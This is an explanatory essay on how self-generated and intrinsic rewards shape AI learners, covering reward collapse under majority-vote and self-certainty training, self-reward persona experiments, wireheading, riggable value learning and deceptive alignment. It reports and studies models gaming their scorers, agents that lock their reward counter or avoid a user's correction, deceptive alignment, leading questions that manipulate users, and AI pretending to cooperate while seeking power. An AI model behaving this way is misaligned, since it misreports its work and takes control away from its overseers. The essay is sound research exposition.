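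The larger model's mathematics scores had also stopped improving early. After ten training steps it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on correct answers scored lower at that point but had overtaken it by the end of training.

Zhao and colleagues also tried having a fixed copy of the original model score the answers. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to each answer. The fixed copy gave this extra text high certainty scores, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed along with the model, the model didn't learn to add solved problems, and training stayed stable.

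### Majority vote as a reward

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards agreement instead. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one:

reward = 1 if an attempt's final answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

Developers can use this method on the questions they want the model to answer, since they don't need to know the solutions. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can become more accurate than the vote it learned from, and that it is nearly as accurate as a model trained on the correct answers to those questions.

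A model trained on the majority vote of its own answers can outperform that vote. One reason is that a wrong vote can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose that out of 32 attempts, ten give the same wrong answer, six give the right one, and the other 16 each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the ten and wrongly withholds reward from the six, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 16.

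### Early gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote for much longer. They used three sets of problems and tested the model on competition problems it had not trained on. With each set, the model's best accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, it matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

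The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 difficult problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, reaching about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply as the model's reward jumped. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because all 32 attempts at a problem earn full reward if they give the same answer.

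This closely resembles the prediction-seeking agent's use of the delusion box. The language model has no screen to put in front of its sensors, but it writes the answers that determine its reward, so it can make them agree. This can happen even if the model has no desire for agreement, because training strengthens whatever earns reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

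- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO was enough.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once, before training, and kept them fixed.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems.

Fixed answers worked where Zhao and colleagues' fixed scorer failed because a stored answer to a particular problem stays the same whatever the model writes. The scorer evaluated each new answer, so the model could add text that raised its score. Keeping a scorer separate from the model helps only if the model can't exploit it in some other way.

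Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a similar rise and fall when they rewarded models for confidence. Most of the models improved for about 20 training steps and then got worse, some ending below where they started. They tested self-certainty and two related measures as rewards, and showed that all three make the model's word choices less varied.

They sorted one model's answers to the MATH500 problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

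| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

The early improvement was almost entirely in format, because the total number of right answers went from 291 to 289. By step 40 it had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown.)

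Zhang and colleagues think these models start out underconfident and become overconfident. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a change of direction in the reasoning, became less common during training. At first this helped the models reach an answer before they ran out of space, but later it led them to settle on their first idea. Models already trained to follow instructions, which start out more confident, improved little or not at all. One exception, a model with extensive training in mathematics, kept improving, presumably because its confident answers were more often right.

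### What later studies found

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026), written partly by researchers who had developed TTRL, largely confirmed this pattern. It compared methods based on confidence and on agreement, and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the collapse depended mostly on the original model, not the details of the method. The paper argues that every such reward *sharpens* the model, making its already likely outputs even more likely.

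Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the more popular answer, three rounds raise the right answer to 92%. If the model instead starts with the right answer 40% of the time, three rounds reduce it to 8%. The average reward for giving the more popular answer rises from 0.60 to 0.92 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the model is becoming more or less accurate.

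*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes the second case as a loop in which a confidently wrong model rewards and reinforces its own mistakes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the most common answer to a complex problem is often wrong. More attempts won't necessarily help. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote among five attempts is right about 32% of the time, and that rate falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

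Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the majority vote. One is chance, because a small sample may not reflect what the model usually answers. The other is bias, where the model's usual answer is wrong. They conclude that bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method makes smaller changes to the model where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it deals only with the effects of chance.

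Other researchers have tried to make inner rewards last longer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between answers and uses the signal selectively, which improves on earlier confidence-based methods. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduces collapse partly by separating the reward from the model being trained. So collapse is not inevitable, at least over the length of these experiments. He et al. also found that training on a small set of problems avoids collapse, even if the model initially prefers the wrong answer to all of them.

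Another option is to bring back an outside check but not human answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes. He and colleagues suggest using tasks where checking is easier than solving, such as factoring a large number, where the factors are hard to find but easy to multiply together. In their early tests, such rewards kept improving a model without the usual collapse. Unlike a vote among the model's own answers, these checks can show that the model is wrong, as a real corridor can for the knowledge-seeking agent.

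### Sixty runs of the same model

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the formula for the reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a model choose each reward itself. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model with 2 billion parameters, for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, including questions about its welfare, AI risk and moral dilemmas.

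1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same prompt.
2. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria.
3. Training made the answers with higher ratings more likely, compared with the others in the group.
4. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher ratings.

Zhong asked the model for the reward in two ways, with 30 runs of each. In one, Zhong simply asked the model to rate its answer. In the other, Zhong told the model that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself.

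All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, one version called itself Llama-3 and another the Guardian Angel of China. Some versions declared love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Many trained versions claimed to have feelings, which the original model always denied, and a few claimed to be suffering.

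Some versions learned to praise their own answers, with lines such as "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." Step 4 did not prevent this because the model read its answer before rating it, so a top mark in the answer could lead it to give a high rating. Training then made such answers more common. This is similar to adding a solved problem to get a higher rating from the fixed scorer.

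The variety among the runs is evidence against the idea that self-reward brings out stable goals the model already had, since those goals should have made the runs end up more alike. Small random differences in the first few answers may have been enough to send the runs in different directions, because each model's early changes then affected how it rated later answers. Zhong found that the trained models were largely self-consistent within a run, so a persona could be fairly stable once it had formed.

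Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not isolate the effects of most of the design choices. We therefore can't tell how much of the variety came from self-reward and how much from other choices, such as prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Many trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret. Zhong thinks a model this small probably doesn't have interests that matter morally, but stresses how poorly we understand the question.

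### Computed, chosen and endorsed

An agent's "own" reward could be one it computes, chooses or endorses. An agent computes a reward if the number comes from its own states or outputs. It chooses a reward if it decides what should count as success. It endorses a reward if it would stand by that definition of success after considering it and the alternatives, like the student who has come to believe that her schoolwork matters.

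| Case | Computed by the agent? | Chosen by the agent? | Endorsed by the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing agent with the box | No, though it can overwrite the number | No | Not part of the theory |
| The other three agents with the box | Yes | No | Not part of the theory |
| Self-certainty | Yes, from its probabilities | No | Not tested |
| Majority vote | Yes, from its answers | No | Not tested |
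| Zhong's experiment | Yes, the model states the number | Partly | Not tested |

Zhong's model chose each rating and could use any criteria. But it did not choose the training, the 0-to-9 scale, or the rule that higher ratings reinforce an answer. It also might not have applied any standard. Before training, when Zhong asked it to rate its answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

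A model can praise an answer without endorsing the standard behind it, particularly if the praise earned the reward. Asking a trained model whether it approves of what it has become would not settle this, since many of these models say yes to everything. A better test would be to show the original model several of the personas, explain that its own ratings could produce any of them, and see whether it consistently chooses one. If the original model preferred to stay as it was, it would be hard to argue that the trained versions had goals it endorsed.

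## What each view implies for teaching machines human values

The personas in Zhong's experiment drifted apart without an outside standard. People who want a machine to hold human values have to supply one, and the right way to do so depends on how reward relates to the learner's goals. If the learner pursues reward, they have to keep it from preferring the reward signal to what the signal measures. If reward only shapes the learner, they have to work out which goals the training produces. If the learner makes its own goals, they have to give it a reason to include human values. In each case, it also matters who has the authority to decide what counts as success and to change that decision later.

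### A learner that pursues its reward

Even a perfect reward function does not solve the value-learning problem for a learner whose goal is the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) describes a hypothetical program that looks after a computer system. Its designers wrote its reward function carefully and trained the program thoroughly before release. The program finds that a number in the computer's memory matches its reward almost exactly, and that changing the number would raise its reward far above the normal range. It then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the number again. The same problem arises in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's box and camera example, even though the measure there is always right.

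One response is to stop making reward the goal. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a *value learner*, an agent that does not know which utility function it should maximize and treats its experience as evidence about the answer. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent considers every future it might bring about and scores each one with all the candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable each candidate would be if that future came about:

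value of an action = Σ P(future | action) × [Σ P(U | future) × U(future)]

The outer sum runs over possible futures and the inner sum over candidate utility functions, U. P(U | future) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything the agent would have observed by then.

Suppose a household robot assigns a 70% probability to its user wanting tea and 30% to her wanting coffee. One candidate reward function gives 1 if she gets tea, and the other gives 1 if she gets coffee. Asking her delays the drink, which lowers the reward by 0.1 under both functions.

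| Action | Score if she wants tea | Score if she wants coffee | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Serve coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ask, then serve what she says | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seize the reward button | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot asks because a guess is too likely to be wrong. If it were 95% sure that she wanted tea, it would serve tea without asking and score 0.95. Seizing the button scores nothing because neither candidate function gives points for it.

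The user has less authority here than she seems to, because the designers choose the candidate functions, their starting probabilities and the rule for what counts as evidence. If they forgot to include the possibility that she wants to be left alone, the robot would keep bringing drinks whatever she said. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent of this kind cannot learn from experience what counts as evidence, because it never observes the user's true utility function and so cannot check its guesses.

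### Judging future plans by the present reward function

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is an earlier version of current-RF optimization, in which the agent scores its plans with its present reward function. At time t, a standard agent and an agent with the remedy try to maximize different sums:

standard agent: Σ γᵏ × rₖ

agent with the remedy: Σ γᵏ × Rₜ(history up to step k)

Here rₖ is the reward signal the agent expects to receive at step k, and Rₜ is its current reward function. With the remedy, the program controlling the computer system would gain nothing by changing the number in memory. A system that nobody else could use would presumably score badly under the function its designers wrote.

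A drawback is that the agent may protect its present reward function even when the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the first version of the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

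| Design | What the agent does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward signal | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present function and plans for the effects of changing it | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Uses the present function and ignores the effects of changing it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |
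| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what she wants | Goes to the user as soon as it can | Diamonds |

The agent in the second row foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user, much as Turner's raspberry-collector avoids the blueberry. The agent in the third row plans as if it will always have its present function, so it has no reason to avoid a correction.

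The two designs that use the present function also differ in who controls that function. An agent that guards its function leaves control with whoever wrote the first version, even if they made mistakes, while an agent that is indifferent to changes leaves it with whoever can reach the agent, whether its owner or a hacker. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

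The remedy also has conditions, one of which is that the reward function must affect the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read the reward function and cooperated only with agents that had a friendly one, the agent would have a reason to rewrite its own. The agent also needs to predict events separately from evaluating them. Everitt and Hutter saw no way to do this with model-free learning, which developers use to train language models.

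### Which goals training instils

If reward only shapes the learner, a correct reward function can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish *outer alignment*, which is providing rewards that match what people want, from *inner alignment*, which is getting the trained policy to have desirable goals.

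In one example, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. The reward was always for opening boxes, so this was a failure of inner alignment.

Ngo and colleagues argue that much more capable models could end up with harmful goals in a similar way. They assume that developers first train a model on large amounts of data and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They expect such models to increasingly plan towards goals, which are outcomes that a model favours and chooses its actions to bring about. Other things being equal, they expect training to favour the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. An unwanted goal could correlate consistently with reward for three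 reasons.

- **Graders make the same mistakes repeatedly.** If people reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, a model that aims to be convincing will score higher than one that aims to be truthful.
- **The goal concerns the feedback process itself.** Raising the number that a supervisor records goes along with reward whatever the reward function says.
- **The goal is useful in many tasks.** Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly strengthen a goal of acquiring them.

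If such a model understood its training, it might seek reward only to protect its goal from change and to get people to trust and release it, which is called *deceptive alignment*. Its good behaviour would earn reward, and the reward would strengthen the goal behind that behaviour.

The intended goal is usually correlated with reward too, so a model could also learn that goal. Ngo and colleagues accept this but doubt that it would be enough. Suppose a model has two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a thorough search for profitable plans is likely to find some that are honest only by the model's standard. This worry is reasonable for a model that searches hard for ways to make money, but less so for one that pursues both goals moderately.

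Later evidence has made parts of the argument less speculative. Early tests of whether models knew facts about their own training were inconclusive, but Ngo and colleagues later found that a version of GPT-4 answered 85% of such questions correctly. More recent models can recognize a test without being asked, as GPT-5.5 did when researchers told it what its grader preferred. The experiments on o3 showed that a model's beliefs about its grader can influence its behavior, and that this influence was stronger late in training, but the attempt to replicate this on Olmo found no effect.

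The evidence on deceptive alignment is more limited. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others, who taught language models to behave well during training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. The experiment shows that deception can persist once a model has learned it, but the researchers deliberately trained these models to deceive.

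Other evidence is more encouraging. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. When OpenAI trained a model for beneficial traits, its behaviour also improved in new areas, though perhaps only because it learned to please graders.

On this view, nobody directly sets the learner's goal. Developers choose the rewards and tasks, and training then produces some goal that fits those rewards and tasks. Unless developers can find out which goal that is, they control only part of the process that produces it.

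### An agent that makes its own goals

An agent that generates its own goals might learn a lot about human values without adopting any. A curious robot would study its user's taste in drinks only while its predictions kept improving. An autotelic robot that picked its goals by learning progress would stop making tea once it had mastered the task, even though its user would most want it to continue then.

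Such an agent may also have reasons to resist learning new values. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. A robot that wants to explore the house has no reason to avoid learning where the stairs are, but it might avoid learning to value quiet if that would stop it from exploring at night.

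Letting an agent make its own goals doesn't remove the value-learning problem. Designers would still have to build a concern for people into whatever generates the goals, for instance as a drive. They would also have to decide how much authority to keep. If they can overrule any goal the agent sets, it pursues its own goals only with their permission. Otherwise, they have to rely on having got the original drive right.

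### Agents that influence what they learn

The formula for a value learner has a weakness because the term P(U | future) uses the probabilities that the agent will have later, which the agent's actions can affect.

Suppose the robot has only stale tea, so serving tea to someone who wants it scores just 0.2, while serving coffee to someone who wants it still scores 1. Asking an honest question scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1, or 0.34. But the robot could instead ask, "You'd like coffee, wouldn't you?" of a user who always says yes to be polite. If the robot accepts any answer as proof of what she wants, this question scores 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. Under a better rule, the robot would not count a yes she would have given anyway as evidence. It would still think it 70% likely that she wants tea, so the leading question would score only 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, and the robot would do best to ask honestly.

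*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. In an *unriggable* process, the agent expects to learn the same reward function on average, whatever it does. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter requirement, that what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that it cannot affect.

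One example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives a reward of 1. In the simulation, the agent moves around a small grid that contains money, a stethoscope and both parents, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is nearer than the mother.

The researchers compared this agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which has the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one.

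| What the agent believes at the start | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father and does what he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
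| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what its mother will say, but its reward function changes only when it hears her answer, so it makes a pointless trip to ask her. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. In the second case, it avoids asking because it knows the answer would be bad news. The third case is unriggable because each answer is equally likely whichever parent the agent asks. But the agent still chooses whose answer counts, and it chooses the father because he is closer.

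Armstrong and colleagues propose counterfactuals as a general remedy. Suppose an agent has to maximize whatever reward function someone writes on a piece of paper and puts in an envelope. The agent cannot influence what the person wrote an hour ago, but if the person will write it an hour from now, the agent can write the paper itself. They would therefore tell the agent to maximize the reward function the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own paper in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what the person would have written.

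This weakens human authority over the agent. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the imagined case. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may therefore have to choose between letting people correct the agent later and ensuring that it cannot influence their corrections.

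An uninfluenceable learning process can also teach the wrong values. The essay *Reward function learning* describes a robot that takes its orders from an infant who answers at random. The robot cannot influence the answers, but they are useless. The process is also uninfluenceable if the robot finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite.

In the comments on the essay, its author points out that when an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns something, the person learns something about themselves, and the person also forms new preferences. People need this help because their preferences are often vague or contradictory, but it also gives the AI a way to manipulate them. A commenter suggests that the AI could act on its best current guess and accept whatever changes people make, without trying to predict how its questions will affect them. That would remove the incentive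 to manipulate people if the designers could keep such predictions out of the AI's planning.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) instead proposes that the agent judge future outcomes by the values people have now, so it gains nothing by changing those values. This protects people from manipulation, but it also means their current values override their later ones, even if they changed their minds for good reasons.

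### Reward modelling, then and now

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out a research plan for teaching an agent what a user wants. The user gives feedback on what the agent does, for example by comparing two short stretches of its behaviour. A *reward model* learns to predict the user's judgements, and its output is the reward for training the agent. The agent and the reward model are trained at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole.

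The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that judging results is easier than producing them, as when a diner judges a meal they could not have cooked. For tasks too complex for people to judge alone, agents already trained this way would help them judge the next agent's work. Leike and colleagues stressed that success was not guaranteed.

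One early agent trained with the method was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving feedback.

Leike and colleagues also write that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for. That is true if the learner's goal is whatever its reward function favours. But if reward only shapes the learner, we could understand the reward function and still not know the learner's goal, as with the agent that collected useless keys. On this second view, reward modelling could at best solve outer alignment.

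Developers still train models on learned judgements of quality, but they now also reward results that a program can check, such as code passing its tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book, observes that developers use human feedback mostly to improve specific skills, not to match specific values. OpenAI's training for beneficial traits is closer to the original aim. The 2018 plan had one agent serving one user, but now many users get the same model, and its developer, rather than the user, usually decides which tests, graders and traits count.

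### When feedback rewards means as if they were ends

Suppose an assistant sees that Alice chose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, she might prefer a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a common way of learning rewards fails to tell these cases apart, and that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous.

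The method assumes that when people compare two clips of behaviour, they judge only the rewards within each clip:

P(prefers clip A) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. But people also look ahead, so they may prefer a clip in which the agent reaches a ladder because the ladder leads to a key. The reward model then learns to give points for being on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward can match each situation's long-term value instead of its actual reward.

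Their main example has three situations. The numbers here are chosen for illustration.

1. In the *common* situation the agent earns nothing and has a 1% chance at each step of being able to move on, so it waits 100 steps on average.
2. The *means* costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or go on to the end.
3. The *end* is worth 100 points, after which the agent returns to the common situation.

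An agent that always moves on earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives 5 points for the means. Moving on now appears to earn 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 5 per step, so the trained agent stays there forever. It loses 1 point per step under the true reward function, which is the worst possible result. The mistaken reward that caused this was only a twentieth of the reward for the end.

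The example depends on the agent being unable to reach the end often but able to stay at the means indefinitely, even though being there is undesirable. The mathematical result covers only this simple case, but agents have failed in similar ways. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent trained with a learned reward function to play Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

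Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the reward model rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

Rewarding an agent for a step toward a goal can help it reach the goal. Simulated animals that got some reward for opening boxes ate more over their lifetimes than those rewarded only for eating. But such a reward is dangerous when the agent can keep collecting it without ever reaching the goal. Dewey's value learner could also mistake a means for an end if its rule of evidence treated every choice of vegetables as a sign that Alice enjoys them.

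### Whose values the machine learns

Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. More recent work tries to represent the differences between people. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a machine that first learns how well different outcomes satisfy each value, such as tidiness. It can then infer from each person's choices how much weight they give to each value. This approach assumes that people understand the values in much the same way and differ mainly in how much they care about them.

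*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses each person's reward as a weighted sum:

person's reward = weight on value 1 × score on value 1 + weight on value 2 × score on value 2 + …

Suppose a robot could vacuum at night, which scores +1 for tidiness and −1 for quiet. Ann gives tidiness a weight of 0.8 and quiet 0.2, so her reward is 0.6. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so his is −0.4. The average is positive, at 0.1, so the robot vacuums.

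But Ben's weights would describe his preferences equally well if both were doubled, since he would still rank every option in the same order. His reward would then be −0.8, the average would be −0.1, and the robot would leave the vacuuming until morning. Someone has to decide how Ben's scale compares with Ann's, because Ann's and Ben's choices alone do not determine it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's values, but points out that a machine that cannot combine them can serve only one person.

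## Designing an agent's inner rewards to serve human purposes

An agent that rewards itself could still serve people if its designers chose its inner rewards well. Singh and colleagues searched for the inner reward that led a simulated animal to eat the most over its lifetime. A designer could instead search for the one that leads a robot to do what people want. The designer would have to decide what the reward should depend on and how to make it reflect a person's purpose.

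### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes classifies reward functions by their inputs. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. The litter counter and the score in a video game are both behaviorist. So is a reward model that learns from human feedback, because it scores only the text a language model has written. Other reward functions also depend on what happens inside the agent. A curiosity bonus, for example, depends on the agent's predictions.

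Intrinsic rewards can be behaviorist or not. A majority vote among a model's own answers is behaviorist, since anyone could read the answers and count them. Self-certainty is not behaviorist, because it depends on probabilities that don't appear in the written answer.

In 2025 Byrnes argued that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to gain power. He was thinking mainly of "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built yet. It would learn a model of the world by reinforcement and plan with it as flexibly as people do.

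1. Designers penalize the agent when they catch it breaking a rule.
2. They cannot catch every violation, so the agent sometimes breaks a rule and profits from it.
3. Training therefore supports "follow the rules" only some of the time, but it consistently supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with it".
4. The agent comes to want the second of these. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision help with almost any task, so it would take them if it were sure that nobody would catch it.

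Byrnes accepts that the argument is not conclusive, because training does not generally find the policy with the highest reward. He considers several reasons an agent might avoid this outcome, including that "follow the rules" is simpler than a rule with an exception. He replies that existing programs already learn exceptions, for example that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

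Designers could also set traps by offering the agent fake chances to break a rule and penalizing it for taking them. Byrnes thinks this would mainly teach the agent to recognize traps. Similarly, a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and he would probably leave if a riot left the gates open.

However, the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. The example suggests that punishment may not remove a desire, but it does not show that training would create one. Byrnes's argument that it would relies on the agent breaking rules during training and benefiting from it, so it matters how often this happens. One critic argued that monitors do not have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the agent would want, whether or not it ever got the chance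 to act on it. For example, a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space, even though it is easy to stop him.

The same critic pointed out that developers reward actions over a short period, and a scheme for gaining power would take too long to be rewarded. Byrnes answered that a good planner can care about results far beyond anything in its training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. This reply is fair for agents that plan as people do, but weaker for systems whose plans stay close to their training tasks.

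Byrnes did not think the argument applied fully to the language models of 2025, which he thought still got most of their competence from predicting text. He expected it to apply more as reinforcement learning contributed more to that competence. An o3 checkpoint behaved a little like the agent he describes when it made a promise it meant to break, because it believed the grader wanted the task finished. But that experiment varied what the model thought the grader rewarded, not whether anyone would catch it.

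### A learning brain steered by innate drives

Byrnes looks to the human brain for a different kind of reward. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds knowledge of the world over a person's lifetime and uses it to plan. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and aversion to pain, and sends reward signals to the learning part.

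Genes can give the steering part a reaction to sugar on the tongue, but they cannot give it a description of a particular friend or a bank account. The learning part has concepts for these things, but it forms them differently in each person, so the steering part has no built-in way to read them.

Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns to translate. Suppose a child touches a hot stove.

1. The steering part reacts to the burn with pain and a jerk of the hand.
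2. Another part of the brain learns to predict this reaction from whatever the child was thinking just beforehand.
3. The next day, the child thinks about touching the stove, and the predictor becomes active.
4. The steering part treats this as bad news about the plan, and the child drops the idea.

The steering part still has no concept of a stove, only a crude reading of what the child is thinking, which it can use when it computes a reward. Byrnes compares this to interpretability research, in which people try to work out what a neural network represents from its internal activity.

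He believes that people's social and moral drives work similarly. Someone who thinks about keeping a lost wallet may feel guilty even if nobody could find out. A reward that responds to the thought can discourage even thefts that nobody would notice, unlike one that responds only to behaviour. An AI designer could therefore try to give a machine such drives.

Any such reading of an agent's thoughts will be imperfect. A commenter objected that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would then also describe what thought-based rewards teach. Getting away with it would include producing the internal pattern that the reward function scores as sincere. The model that learned to exploit Zhao and colleagues' fixed scorer did something similar.

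Byrnes partly agreed. He said his pessimistic argument applies to at least some thought-based rewards, including curiosity, which he thinks makes an agent harder to align. He hoped to work out whether and how it fails for others, but had not done so when he made the argument, so his proposal is a research direction and not yet a design.

One reason for hope is that an agent will not plan to deceive the reward function until it wants to. If thought-based rewards gave it a real dislike of lying while it was still too naive to fake sincerity, it might have no reason to start faking later. This depends on the order in which the agent learns things, as does Byrnes's "finders keepers" argument about wireheading. A commenter suggested a simple test in which an agent sometimes comes across information it is not supposed to use, such as a coding agent's hidden tests. Researchers could then compare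 how quickly agents with different thought-based rewards start to misuse the information. Byrnes offered no such experiments with his argument.

### The purpose framework

Other researchers start from robots that already motivate themselves. These open-ended learning robots keep acquiring skills without a fixed task and set their own goals, as autotelic agents do. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) point out that such robots can spend a long time learning useless things, or learn to do things that people do not want. The framework is meant to direct this learning without prescribing every task.

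A *purpose* is what a person wants a robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever the robot is. The robot's internal version of a purpose is called a *desire* in the original framework and a *robot purpose* in the revised one. Desires that designers build in are *needs*, and desires that the robot learns from people are *missions*. In each place, the robot has to turn a desire into concrete goals.

Suppose a household robot's user wants one to three pieces of fruit in a container.

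| Part of the framework | In a kitchen with apples | In a shop with pears |
|---|---|---|
| Human purpose | One to three pieces of fruit in a container | The same |
| Robot's desire | Its internal version of that purpose | The same |
| Robot's goal | Camera images that it classifies as apples in a basket | Camera images that it classifies as pears in a bag |
| State of the world | One to three apples in the basket | One to three pears in the bag |

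Each desire has its own utility function, and in the original version a mission takes its utilities from the user's purpose. The robot can then compute its own reward:

reward for an observation = utility of the situation that the observation represents

Suppose a robot's designers assign a utility of 1 to having two pieces of fruit in a container. The robot then gets a reward of 1 when its camera shows two apples in the basket. It can practise until it has the skill, and it may discover that it first has to learn to open doors. Its designers could also give it a need to learn about handling fruit, to focus its curiosity on something useful.

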